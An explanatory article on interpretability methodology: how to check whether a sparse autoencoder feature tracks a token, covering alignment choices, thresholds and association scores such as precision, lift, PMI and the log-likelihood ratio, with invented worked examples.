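# Measuring whether an interpretability feature tracks a token

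## Sparse features, tokens and the claim that one tracks the other

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a language model between input and output text. One of its standard tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers name the features after training, often for a word, number or language on which they fire, such as "the", "24" or Arabic. Anyone can check such a name by comparing where the feature fires with where the named text occurs. But "this feature tracks 24" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

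### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Developers tune tokenizers to compress text rather than to split it by meaning, as *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out, so the cuts can fall in odd places. For example, one tokenizer splits " Pattern" into " P", with its leading space, and "attern".

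Whether a number is a single token depends on the model. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) illustrates this with the sum 347 + 231 = 578. Llama 3 processes "347" as one token and generates "578" in one step, while Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 process each digit separately and generate the answer in three steps. Likewise, "24" is one token in Llama 3 but two in Gemma 2, so no Gemma 2 feature can fire on a "24" token. The closest equivalent is a feature that fires on a "4" that follows a "2". Of 120 recent papers on numeric reasoning that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed, only about 10% reported how their models split numbers. The examples below assume that "24" is a single token.

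### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Each layer of the model holds a list of numbers, the vector x, at each position in a text. Single entries in that list rarely have a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more distinct properties than it has neurons by representing each property with its own combination of neurons.

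A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. Its first half, the encoder, computes one number for each feature i:

aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights as long as x, and the dot means that the encoder multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The constant bᵢ shifts the result, and the maximum turns anything negative into zero. The number aᵢ is the feature's activation at that position. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the model's activity from the activations:

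x̂ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ, c is a constant vector, and n is the number of features, which is usually far larger than the number of entries in x.

With so many features available, the network could copy its input by switching on a large share of them at once, and nobody would learn anything from the result. The training objective therefore adds a sparsity penalty, λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ), to the squared difference between x and x̂, so that every non-zero activation increases the total. Raising the constant λ makes fewer features fire but also makes the copy less accurate. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes the JumpReLU variant, which uses a threshold to make features behave almost like on-off switches. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called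 BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations. Its autoencoders rewrite vectors of 4,096 numbers from the model Qwen3.5-9B with 65,536 features, of which 128 on average, or one in 512, are active at once.

A researcher sees a feature's activations on a text as a row of numbers, one for each token. For example, suppose the text "Platform 24 is closed" has four tokens, and a feature's activations on them are 0, 7.3, 0.4 and 0. If the researcher counts any activation above 1 as firing, the feature fires once, on "24".

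An activation on "24" can reflect the token itself, something earlier in the text, or something the model is about to write, so it doesn't establish that the feature detects "24". Attention, the part of the model that moves information between positions, has already added information from "Platform" to the vector at that position, and the model will use the same vector to predict the next token.

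### How a feature gets its name

Features come out of training without labels, so a person, or increasingly another language model, reads the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, looks for what the highlighted tokens have in common, and writes a short label. Some labellers also look at which tokens the feature makes more or less likely to come next, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Fernandez-Boullon and Magarinos-Docampo (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, observe that existing analyses describe features almost exclusively by lists of their strongest tokens or by their decoder weights.

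*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) shows how much the quality of labels can vary within one study. The researchers ran the encoder over 50 examples and found each feature's strongest tokens on average. One feature's strongest tokens included "matrix", "rows", "theta" and "digits", and they named it for structured mathematics. Another's included "think", "values", "formula", "remember" and "must", which pointed to procedural language. But that feature also picked up common function words, and the researchers added a caveat that few labels carry, calling their reading suggestive rather than definitive.

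*Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, defines a feature as one of the numerical values that represent an input, and a concept as a quality that the input may or may not have. Someone who labels a feature with a concept claims that the value corresponds to the quality. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) object that a label written from the texts that most activate a feature is only correlational. It describes what the feature occurs with but doesn't show what would change in the model if someone switched the feature off.

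### Five things that "this feature tracks 24" can mean

The table gives an invented example of each.

| Claim | What the feature does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| On the token | Fires wherever "24" stands | Fires on "24" in a price, a date and a page number |
| On the token in context | Fires on "24" only in some kinds of text | Fires on "24" in clock times, silent on "24" in prices |
| Before the token | Fires ahead of "24" and makes it more likely | Fires on "open" in "open 24 hours" |
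| Somewhere in the text | Fires in texts that contain "24", at any position | Fires on "departs" and "platform" all through a timetable that lists a 24 |
| Quantity or meaning | Fires for the amount, however the writer puts it | Fires on "two dozen eggs", silent on "Route 24" |

The choice determines which positions count as hits, so it affects both precision (the fraction of firings that are hits) and the base rate (the fraction of all positions that are hits).

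Features that fire only on one token are common. In their smallest dictionary, with 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found many that each fired on a single token and apparently on every instance of it, such as one for " P" at the start of words like " Pattern". *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) argues that autoencoder features are organised around the most common tokens and short token sequences, and found that about three quarters of features could be switched on by a single token. One reason to expect this is the training objective, which requires an autoencoder to rebuild the activity at every token. Wang and colleagues argue that it therefore rewards capturing wording and formatting as well as meaning.

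Such a feature can also reveal little about the model. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the trained model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Single-token features still appeared, including ones for "span", "file" and "nature", while the other features mostly made no sense.

A feature may activate on a token in any context or only in some. Researchers can distinguish these cases by collecting occurrences of the token from many kinds of text and examining those where the feature doesn't activate. If those occurrences have something in common, the feature's activation depends partly on context.

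The best-known example of a token-in-context feature is one for "the" in mathematical prose, also from Bricken and colleagues. It fires most strongly on "the" when the surrounding text is mathematical, and it raises the probability of words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In a larger dictionary from the same model, over a hundred features responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. One raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier" in machine learning text. Others did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup" in abstract algebra, and for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" in gravitation and field theory. The " P" feature also split by context when the autoencoder had more features. Whether a researcher finds a token feature or a token-in-context feature thus depends partly on the dictionary size they chose.

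Bricken and colleagues suggest that a model might keep a separate feature for "the" in physics texts because it gives more precise predictions than combining a general "the" feature with a general physics feature. The combination could only add a push towards words that follow "the" to a push towards words that occur in physics, whereas a dedicated feature can favour exactly the nouns that follow "the" in a physics text. They also allow that the sparsity penalty may have encouraged the splitting, since one specific feature is penalised less than two general ones.

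The same feature also fires, less strongly, on "special" and "this" in mathematical text where no "the" is present. Like "the", these words tend to be followed by a noun phrase. So "a mathematical noun phrase is coming", which is a claim about what comes next, describes the feature at least as well as "the, in mathematics". A researcher can separate the two descriptions by looking for places where only one applies, either a mathematical noun phrase that opens without "the" or a "the" in mathematical prose that is not followed by a mathematical noun phrase.

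Some features have little to do with the current token and mainly predict the next one. Bricken and colleagues report one that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Their feature for DNA sequences fires on the punctuation in "5'-TCT" just before the sequence begins, and when they switched it off, the model's predictions of the letters that followed got worse. Liu and Deng explain that the encoder weights determine which inputs activate a feature and the decoder direction determines which outputs it promotes, so the two sets of tokens can differ. In Llama 3.1, they found features tied to input tokens mostly in the early layers and features tied to output tokens mostly in the late ones.

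A feature can fire much more than one token before its word appears. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. When asked to complete a rhyming couplet, the model activated features for "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the line that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" features at that point in 25 poems, the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. The "green" feature also fires on the word "green" in ordinary text, including misspellings, so one feature can fit two rows of the table.

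A feature that is active just before "24" does not necessarily help to predict it, because a feature that is active throughout a timetable will also be active before each "24" in it. Ablation tests this by setting the feature's activation to zero just before "24" and checking whether the model gives "24" a lower probability. If the probability hardly changes, the feature only co-occurs with the token.

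Recording only whether a feature fired somewhere in a document also brings in features that go with a whole passage. The DNA feature keeps firing along a sequence, so its firing will correlate with the presence of the token "GCC" in a document, but this does not show that the feature fires on "GCC". Some methods work at this level by design. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) keep only each feature's highest activation in a text when they pick candidate features. The autoencoders that Wang and colleagues propose average the model's activity over spans of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding it, so individual positions have no activations of their own. With that kind of data, the simplest check is to replace "24" with another number, leave the rest of the passage alone, and see whether the feature still fires. If it does,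 it was following the subject of the passage.

The strongest claim is that a feature represents the quantity, or more generally what the word means. For example, Lindsey and colleagues described to the model a patient 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and features for preeclampsia became active although the word was not in the prompt. At least one of those features fires most strongly on the word "preeclampsia" itself. A labeller who saw only the texts that activated it most could easily have called it a word detector, understating what it represents.

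A model may have no single feature for a quantity. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found some features that represented a sum near 92 and others that represented a sum ending in 5, which together produced the answer 95. Someone looking for a "95" feature in this example might well find only a feature for the sum's approximate size or one for its last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 also appeared in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45.

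Changing the wording distinguishes the claim that a feature tracks meaning from the other claims. A feature for the quantity 24 should still fire when the text says "two dozen", but not when "24" is a bus route number. A proper test takes more care than swapping one phrase. A feature is also not especially likely to track meaning in the first place. When Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from an ordinary token-level autoencoder, fewer than one in five followed a stable concept or function that no surface rule could explain.

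### Relying on the label

Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring among the uses of a good set of features, since someone could watch a feature to see when the model is dealing with whatever the feature stands for. In practice, that person relies on the feature's label. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a study on making models less toxic, researchers fed abusive words through an autoencoder, took the features that fired most strongly or most often, and discarded the irrelevant ones after reading automatically written explanations on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. A wrong explanation at that step can lead researchers to discard a useful feature or keep a useless one.

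Each misreading causes a different error in a monitor built on the feature. If the feature needs a particular context to fire, the monitor will miss the token everywhere else. If it fires before the token, the monitor can raise an alarm for a word the model never writes. If it responds to the topic of a passage, the monitor will raise alarms throughout, whether or not the word appears. A monitor meant to detect a model changing its mind will be of little use if its feature fires on "wait". Ma and colleagues found that many supposed reasoning features respond to cue words of this kind.

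Explanations go wrong just as easily. Suppose a "24" feature fires while a model answers a question about a delivery. An auditor might write that the model worked out the quantity 24 and used it. But if the feature fires on the token, the auditor has learned only that the question contained "24".

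## Lining up activations with a reference text

Scoring the association between a feature and a token requires two lists. One records whether the feature fired and the other whether the token was present, with matching entries referring to the same stretch of text. Several decisions in building the lists can change the score, so a researcher should make them before computing it and report them with the result.

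### Which text supplies the tokens

The simplest reference text is the model's input. Every input token already has an activation, and scoring large amounts of text takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything. Bricken and colleagues compared their Arabic feature with the presence of Arabic script over 40 million tokens. But this kind of score only measures how a feature responds to input, and a feature that fires on "24" in the input may have nothing to do with whether the model outputs "24".

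Monitoring a model's output requires text that the model generated. A language model takes each token it generates as input before generating the next, so generated tokens have activations too. Each generated token has two relevant positions, the one from which the model predicted it and the following one, where the model read it. If the question contains "24" and the researcher scores the question and answer together, a feature that fires only on numbers in questions can appear to track the output.

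If the model answers 26 when the correct answer is 24, its text may not contain "24". With a separate correct answer, such as a worked solution from a dataset, the researcher can check whether the feature fires when the answer should be 24, whatever the model wrote. But token positions in the solution don't match positions in the text the model processed, so the researcher can check only whether the feature fired anywhere and whether the token occurs anywhere in the solution. This yields one entry per problem instead of one per token.

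### Comparing vector-based reasoning with written solutions

For some models, a separate solution is the only reference available. The Coconut and CODI methods train a language model to reason without writing down the intermediate steps. An ordinary model turns the vector from its last layer into a token and reads that token back. Models trained with these methods feed the vector itself back in (CODI passes it through a small extra network first), usually six times, and then write the answer. Most studies of these models decode the vectors directly, without a sparse autoencoder, but face the same matching problem.

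The usual way to decode a vector is to multiply it by the model's output matrix, which scores every token in the vocabulary, and look at the highest-scoring tokens. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the top five tokens with the intermediate results in a reference solution. The decoded results matched 97.1% of the time on one-step problems, 83.9% on two-step problems and 75.0% on three-step problems. These figures cover only problems that the model answered correctly, and the paper gives no chance rate for comparison, so it's hard to know how often an unrelated number would also have appeared in the top five.

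In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) set a harder test by looking for the whole solution. In one of their problems, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. In the model's vectors, 3 and 10 were among the top tokens one step before 30 ranked first, and 5 and 8 were among them one step before 40 ranked first. Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated this kind of reading with a backward search from the final answer. It checks that each calculation's inputs appear in the top ten tokens at an earlier position than its result. The search can therefore use the order of the numbers even though their positions don't line up with the written solution. It ignores signs such as + and ×, which the vectors rarely encode.

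The result depended heavily on what counted as a match. For Coconut trained on the small model GPT-2, the search found the dataset's own solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting numbers from the question stand in for missing inputs raised it to 93%. In the three other models, the vectors mostly held results without the numbers that produced them, and the same allowance raised the rate from 8–17% to 65–71%.

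A rule that lenient might match almost anything, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for five random solutions from other problems with the same number of steps. Even when numbers from the question were allowed, the best of the five turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the 93%. But the correct solution also turned up in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong, so finding it doesn't establish that the model followed it. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational.

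They also tried defining a match by how the decoded number responds to edits. They proposed a calculation that a vector might hold, changed one of its numbers in the question, and checked whether the top decoded number changed to the new correct result. For the same Coconut model, they verified a complete chain of steps in 93% of correct answers when one of three such edits had to succeed for each step, and in 67% when all three had to. A number that is present for some other reason is unlikely to pass this test. The test can also fail when the model does hold the calculation, for instance if the model computes the answer differently after the edit.

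*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) plots the probability that the decoding gives, at each position, to the known correct intermediate value, rather than using a cutoff like "top ten". Researchers also have to choose a decoder. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), which studies a model that reasons by running the same layers repeatedly, decodes each state once with the output matrix alone and once after passing it through the model's final two blocks.

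*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) disputes that Coconut's vectors hold much readable information. It reports that they lie far from the vectors for ordinary tokens and that disturbing them hardly affects the model's reasoning, and concludes that they serve mainly as placeholders. A top-ten match can still succeed when the vectors are far from those of ordinary tokens, because a ranking always has a top ten, however far away the nearest token is. The effect of disturbing the vectors may depend partly on the task. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that, without any reasoning vectors, their models gave nearly the same answers to two sets of logic puzzles, but that the models needed at least some of the vectors for arithmetic.

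### Which position

When activations and tokens share positions, the researcher still has to decide which token each activation goes with. Write aₜ for the feature's activation at position t, and let mₜ be 1 if the token at position t is a match and 0 if it isn't. Three alignments are common:

- Current token: compare aₜ with mₜ.
- Next token: compare aₜ with mₜ₊₁.
- Window: compare aₜ with whether any of mₜ₊₁ to mₜ₊ₖ is 1, for a window of k tokens.

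The current token is the natural choice for testing whether a feature detects "24", and the next token for testing whether it predicts "24". A window suits features that fire further ahead. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found "rabbit" features active at a line break, a line before the word itself, and next-token alignment would count these as failures. But a window also makes more positions count as matches, so a feature that fires at random will match more often.

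A window can also extend backwards, to catch features that stay active after the token. It's better to score the two directions separately than to use one window that extends both ways, because an ordinary language model processes text from left to right. Firing after "24" can reflect the token itself, but firing before "24" can only reflect a prediction or something else in the earlier text.

Step numbering is easy to get wrong. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, found that a vector-reasoning model stored the two intermediate values of three-step problems in the third and fifth of its six vectors. *Scratchpad Thinking*, which applied sparse autoencoders and other methods to CODI, reports that even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps do the calculations. These findings agree only if *Scratchpad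 Thinking* counts steps from zero. A researcher who counted from one would look for the stored numbers in the vectors that do the calculations.

### What counts as an occurrence

A tokenizer may have separate tokens for "the", "The", " the" with a leading space, and " The". If a feature fires on all four but the match rule accepts only " the", its firings on the other three look false. If the rule accepts all four, a feature that fires only on "The" at the start of a sentence looks unreliable even though it's specific. It is safest to record the variants separately and merge them only if their activations look alike.

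Whether to merge inflections such as "open", "opens" and "opened" depends on the claim being tested. They differ in spelling but share most of their meaning, so a feature that fires on all three tracks something broader than a single token. Merging them from the start makes such a feature indistinguishable from one that fires only on "open".

Numbers need their own matching rule because a text search for "24" also finds it inside "2024", "1,240" and "24.5". A tokenizer that groups digits in threes might split "2024" into "202" and "4", so the match would span two token positions. Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by discarding difficult cases. For their test with altered questions, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept only problems in which every number was a single token and no number appeared twice, because they couldn't know which occurrence of a repeated number to change. This left 460 of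 1,194 problems. Filtering makes the matching cleaner, but the result applies only to problems with short, distinct numbers.

When the tokenizer splits a word or number into several tokens, the researcher has to choose which of them count as occurrences. Bricken and colleagues encountered this problem with Arabic letters, which computers store as two bytes and their tokenizer often split into two tokens. The Arabic feature typically fired only on the last token of a split letter, while a different feature fired on the first. Counting both tokens as occurrences would make the Arabic feature appear to miss half of each split letter, so counting only the last token removes those misses.

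Placing the match on a word's last piece is usually a sensible default, since that is the first position where the model has processed the whole word. But a model can sometimes predict a word from its opening, so the feature may activate earlier. Printing the average activation on each piece for a few dozen occurrences will usually show which piece to use.

A single token is sometimes too little to establish a match. "CAT" can be part of a DNA sequence or an ordinary word in capitals, so Bricken and colleagues judged groups of at least two tokens when deciding whether a passage was DNA. Ma and colleagues looked for phrases as well as tokens. They ranked each token by the feature's mean activation across its occurrences, then did the same for pairs of adjacent tokens that occurred at least three times and triples that occurred at least twice.

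### What to count

The entries in the two lists can stand for positions, sequences or documents. A sequence is the text that the model processes at once, which may be all or part of a document. Counting positions keeps the most information and is the only option that can support a claim about where a feature fires. Counting sequences or documents makes sense when the reference is a separate correct answer, when a label applies to a whole text, or when a monitor will raise at most one alarm per document. The base rate rises with the size of the unit, so scores for different units aren't directly comparable.

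To get one activation per sequence, researchers often take the maximum:

A(x) = max over t of aₜ

where x is the sequence. Ma and colleagues chose the maximum because it keeps the most salient activation and is less sensitive than other summaries to the length of the text and to repetitions of the same cue. A sum, by comparison, would grow with every repetition.

Taking the maximum doesn't remove the effect of length, however. Suppose a feature has a 1% chance of firing at each position, independently of the text. The chance that it fires at least once in n positions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% for 100 tokens and over 99% for 500. Long texts are also more likely to contain any given token, so the feature will appear to track the token in a collection of mixed lengths. Cutting the texts to equal length before taking the maximum removes that effect. The maximum also discards the position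 where the feature fired.

An average partly reflects how often the feature fired, but the result depends on when the averaging happens. In the comparisons by Wang and colleagues, ordinary token-level autoencoders computed the activations at each token, set the small ones to zero and then averaged, while their own autoencoders averaged the model's vectors first. Suppose the encoder gives a feature values of 4 at one token and −6 at the next, before setting negative values to zero. Zeroing first gives an average of (4 + 0)/2 = 2, but averaging first gives −1, which becomes 0, so the result no longer shows that the feature fired at the first token.

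### When a feature counts as firing

The simplest threshold is zero, which needs no tuning and uses the autoencoder's own distinction between active and inactive. But many features also activate weakly on unrelated text. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens that Bricken and colleagues' model was trained on, and 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was active. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5. The same feature can therefore look like a mediocre or a nearly perfect detector of Arabic, depending on the threshold.

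Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they change the model's predictions more. In their one-layer model, a feature's effect on next-token scores is roughly proportional to its activation. They acknowledge that the argument is less secure for larger models. A high threshold excludes weak firings on real occurrences, which lowers recall.

A fixed threshold such as 1 or 5 is easy to report, but it doesn't carry over well between features, because one may peak at 3 and another at 60. Setting the threshold at a fraction of each feature's maximum, such as half, puts features on a common scale. But the maximum depends on how much text the researcher searched, and a single extreme activation can push the threshold above most ordinary activations. A high percentile of the non-zero activations is more stable.

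An activation of zero also means different things for different autoencoders. The BatchTopK rule that Wang and colleagues use ranks activations across a batch of inputs and sets all but the largest to zero. If a researcher applies that rule while scoring, a weak activation on "24" could be kept in a batch where few other features fire strongly but set to zero in a batch where many do. A cutoff fixed in advance avoids this.

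Correlating a feature's raw activation with the presence of the token doesn't require a firing threshold. Bricken and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.74 between the Arabic feature and Arabic script. The correlation is useful alongside other measures, but a monitor that either raises an alarm or doesn't will still need a threshold.

### One passage under two sets of choices

The passage "Gate 24 is open. Open 24 hours since 2024." is invented, as are its tokens and activations. Set A matches only the token " 24", with its leading space, and counts any activation above zero as firing. Set B matches any token that reads "24", with or without the space, and counts the feature as firing when its activation is at least half its maximum in the passage, which is 3.05. Both sets count positions and compare each activation with the token at the same position.

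| Token | Activation | A: fires | A: match | B: fires | B: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gate" | 0 | | | | |
| " 24" | 6.1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| " is" | 0 | | | | |
| " open" | 0.3 | yes | | | |
| "." | 0 | | | | |
| " Open" | 2.2 | yes | | | |
| " 24" | 5.4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| " hours" | 0.8 | yes | | | |
| " since" | 0 | | | | |
| " 20" | 0 | | | | |
| "24" | 3.4 | yes | | yes | yes |
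| "." | 0 | | | | |

Under Set A, the feature fires six times, two of them on a match. Under Set B, it fires three times, all on a match. Set B is better than Set A for testing a claim about the digits "24", but worse if the claim is about the number 24, because it counts the year 2024 as a match. Set B also leaves out the weak firings on " open", " Open" and " hours", which might be the first hint that the feature is related to opening times.

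The other choices also affect the counts. If Set A used the next token instead of the current one, only one of the six firings would count, the one on " Open". If Set A counted sentences, the feature would fire in both sentences, and both contain " 24", so no false firings would be recorded.

### Data for choosing and held-out data

With this many options, a researcher who tries several and reports the best will get a misleadingly high score even for a feature that doesn't track the token. To avoid this, the researcher can split the text in two before looking at any of it. The first part is used to choose the feature, token, match rule, alignment and threshold. The researcher then fixes these choices and computes the score on the second part. If the threshold is a fraction of the maximum activation, that maximum must also come from the first part.

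The split should keep each document whole. Neighbouring positions share a subject and often the same phrases, so a random split of positions would put parts of the same document, such as a timetable, on both sides. Repeated documents cause the same leak and should be removed before the split. Wang and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tested whether features followed a stable concept. For each feature, they took ten strongly activating passages, each from a different held-out document, and required at least six to share the concept, so a feature couldn't pass because of several excerpts from one article.

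Held-out text from the same source shares the patterns of the text used to choose the feature. If every "24" in a collection of timetables is a departure time, a feature for departure times will pass as a "24" feature on the held-out timetables as easily as it did on the others. Ma and colleagues found each feature's strongest tokens in reasoning text, then inserted them into a different kind of text, without their usual context. The equivalent test for the "24" feature would be to choose it on timetables and score it on recipes or football results.

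## Precision, recall and the base rate

Once the two lists are aligned, each position falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the feature fires there and whether the token is present. The usual association scores are all calculated from the sizes of these groups, but they weight the groups differently. Because most tokens are rare, the same feature can look excellent on one score and useless on another.

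### The two-by-two table

The counts below are invented. They describe a "24" feature over 100,000 positions, of which 100 hold the token.

| | "24" present | "24" absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | a = 80 | b = 40 | 120 |
| Feature silent | c = 20 | d = 99,860 | 99,880 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | N = 100,000 |

Four simple fractions come first:

- Precision, a/(a + b), is the share of firings on which the token is present. Here it is 80/120, or 67%.
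- Recall, a/(a + c), is the share of the token's occurrences on which the feature fires, 80/100 or 80%.
- The false-positive rate, b/(b + d), is the share of positions without the token on which the feature fires anyway, 40/99,900 or 0.04%.
- The base rate, (a + c)/N, is 0.1%.

Each of these measures is easy to misread on its own. A feature that fires everywhere has perfect recall. Almost any feature has high precision if its label is loose enough. For example, a feature labelled "words" will be on a word nearly every time it fires. A low false-positive rate means little when the feature is sparse. A feature that fired at 120 positions, none of them "24", would still have a rate of only 0.12%. Accuracy, (a + d)/N, is no more informative, since it is 99.94% in the example and would be 99.9% for a feature that never fired.

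Papers also differ in what they treat as the predictor. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite built on artificial data in which the true features are known, uses the autoencoder's feature, as the table above does. Studies that score a written explanation usually treat the explanation as the predictor and the feature's actual firing as the right answer. That swaps b and c, which also swaps precision and recall.

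*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested which scores detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. Accuracy failed both tests, because most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the unit, and those inputs largely determine the score. Precision and recall each failed one. For concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, nearly every score detected labels that were too broad, so the failures come mainly from the concepts being rare. Ordinary correlation and F1 were among the scores that passed both tests. F1 is 2a/(2a + b + c), or 0.73 for the "24" feature. It leaves out d, so a large number of empty positions can't inflate it.

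### Lift, mutual information and small counts

Lift divides precision by the base rate:

lift = aN / ((a + b)(a + c))

For the "24" feature, precision divided by the base rate is 0.667/0.001, so "24" is about 667 times as common where the feature fires as in the text overall. Pointwise mutual information is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, about 9.4, so it ranks features in the same order.

Church and Hanks (1990) popularised the measure for pairs of words in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. Their results also show its main weakness, which is that it becomes unstable when counts are very small. In 44 million words of newswire, "drink" and "martinis" scored 12.6 with three occurrences together, while "drink" and "water" scored 7.2 with 43. They therefore ignored pairs seen five times or fewer, a cutoff they called arbitrary, which would exclude "drink" and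 "martinis" but keep "drink" and "water".

More data reduces that instability, but rare tokens still have an advantage. Lift can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate. A perfect detector of a token that fills 5% of positions has a lift of 20, whereas a feature with 10% precision for a token at one position in 1,000 has a lift of 100. Ranking these features by mutual information therefore puts the poor detector of the rare token above the perfect detector of the common one. As a very rough guide, Church and Hanks found that word pairs scoring above 3 tended to be interesting. For the rare token here, a score of 3 would mean a precision of 0.8%.

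The log-likelihood ratio deals with small counts by asking how much evidence there is against chance. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, proposed it for text, where rare events are the normal case. Applied to a feature, it compares two accounts of the data. In one, "24" is equally common whether or not the feature fires. In the other, it has a separate rate for each case. For k occurrences in n positions at rate p, the log-likelihood is

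ℓ(p; k, n) = k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)

and the score is

G² = 2[ℓ(p₁; a, a + b) + ℓ(p₂; c, c + d) − ℓ(p; a, a + b) − ℓ(p; c, c + d)]

where p₁ = a/(a + b) is the rate when the feature fires, p₂ = c/(c + d) is the rate when it is silent, and p is the base rate.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no lists:

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

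The phi coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. Multiplying its square by the number of observations, N, gives the chi-squared statistic, which is used in an older test of association.

The next table compares the "24" feature with a hypothetical feature that fires once in 100,000 positions, by coincidence on a token that occurs only there.

| Score | "24" feature | Single coincidence |
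|---|---|---|
| Precision | 67% | 100% |
| Recall | 80% | 100% |
| Lift | 667 | 100,000 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 9.4 | 16.6 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Chi-squared | about 53,300 | 100,000 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 1,048 | 25 |

Only the log-likelihood ratio puts the "24" feature ahead. Dunning found the same pattern in about 32,000 words of text from a Swiss bank. Of the 18 word pairs tied at the top of his chi-squared ranking, 17 occurred once, including "wood pulp" and "window frames". All 18 scored 31,777. "The swiss", which occurred 110 times, scored 525 on chi-squared but ranked first by the log-likelihood ratio.

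A feature can have a large log-likelihood ratio and still be a poor detector, though. Multiplying every count in the table by ten multiplies the ratio by ten but leaves precision and recall unchanged. Suppose a feature and a token each occur at 40,000 of 40 million positions and coincide at 80, where chance would give 40. The ratio is about 31, higher than the ratio for the single coincidence, but precision is only 0.2%. Researchers can use the ratio to discard associations that rest on too little evidence, but they need other scores to judge the rest. Sketch Engine, a text search tool, offers mutual information alongside the log-likelihood ratio.

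The Matthews correlation has a different limitation. When both the feature and the token are rare, it is close to the square root of precision times recall, so it doesn't show which of the two is low. A value of 0.7 could come from a feature that is right every time it fires but misses half the token's occurrences, or from one that catches every occurrence but is wrong half the times it fires. Monitors built on these two features would behave quite differently.

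### How the base rate determines precision

Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Of N positions, πN hold the token, and the feature fires on rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N positions don't hold the token, and the feature fires on f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the first group of firings divided by all firings, and N cancels:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

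Written as odds, the relationship is simpler:

precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × π / (1 − π)

So firing multiplies the odds that the token is present by r/f. Whether the result is high depends on the odds at the start.

Suppose a feature has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 5%. When it fires, the odds that the token is present are multiplied by 19. On a test set where half the positions hold the token, the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 19 to 1, which is a precision of 95%. If the token occurs at one position in 1,000, the odds start at 1 to 999 and precision is about 1.9%. In a million positions, the feature would fire on 950 of the token's 1,000 occurrences and on 49,950 other positions, or about 53 false alarms for each correct firing.

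| Base rate | Precision | Lift | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 1.9 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 68% | 6.8 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 16% | 16 | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 19 | 0.13 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 19 | 0.04 |

The feature separates the two kinds of position equally well in every row. As the token gets rarer, precision falls sharply and the Matthews correlation also falls, but lift rises tenfold. Someone looking only at lift would think the feature had improved.

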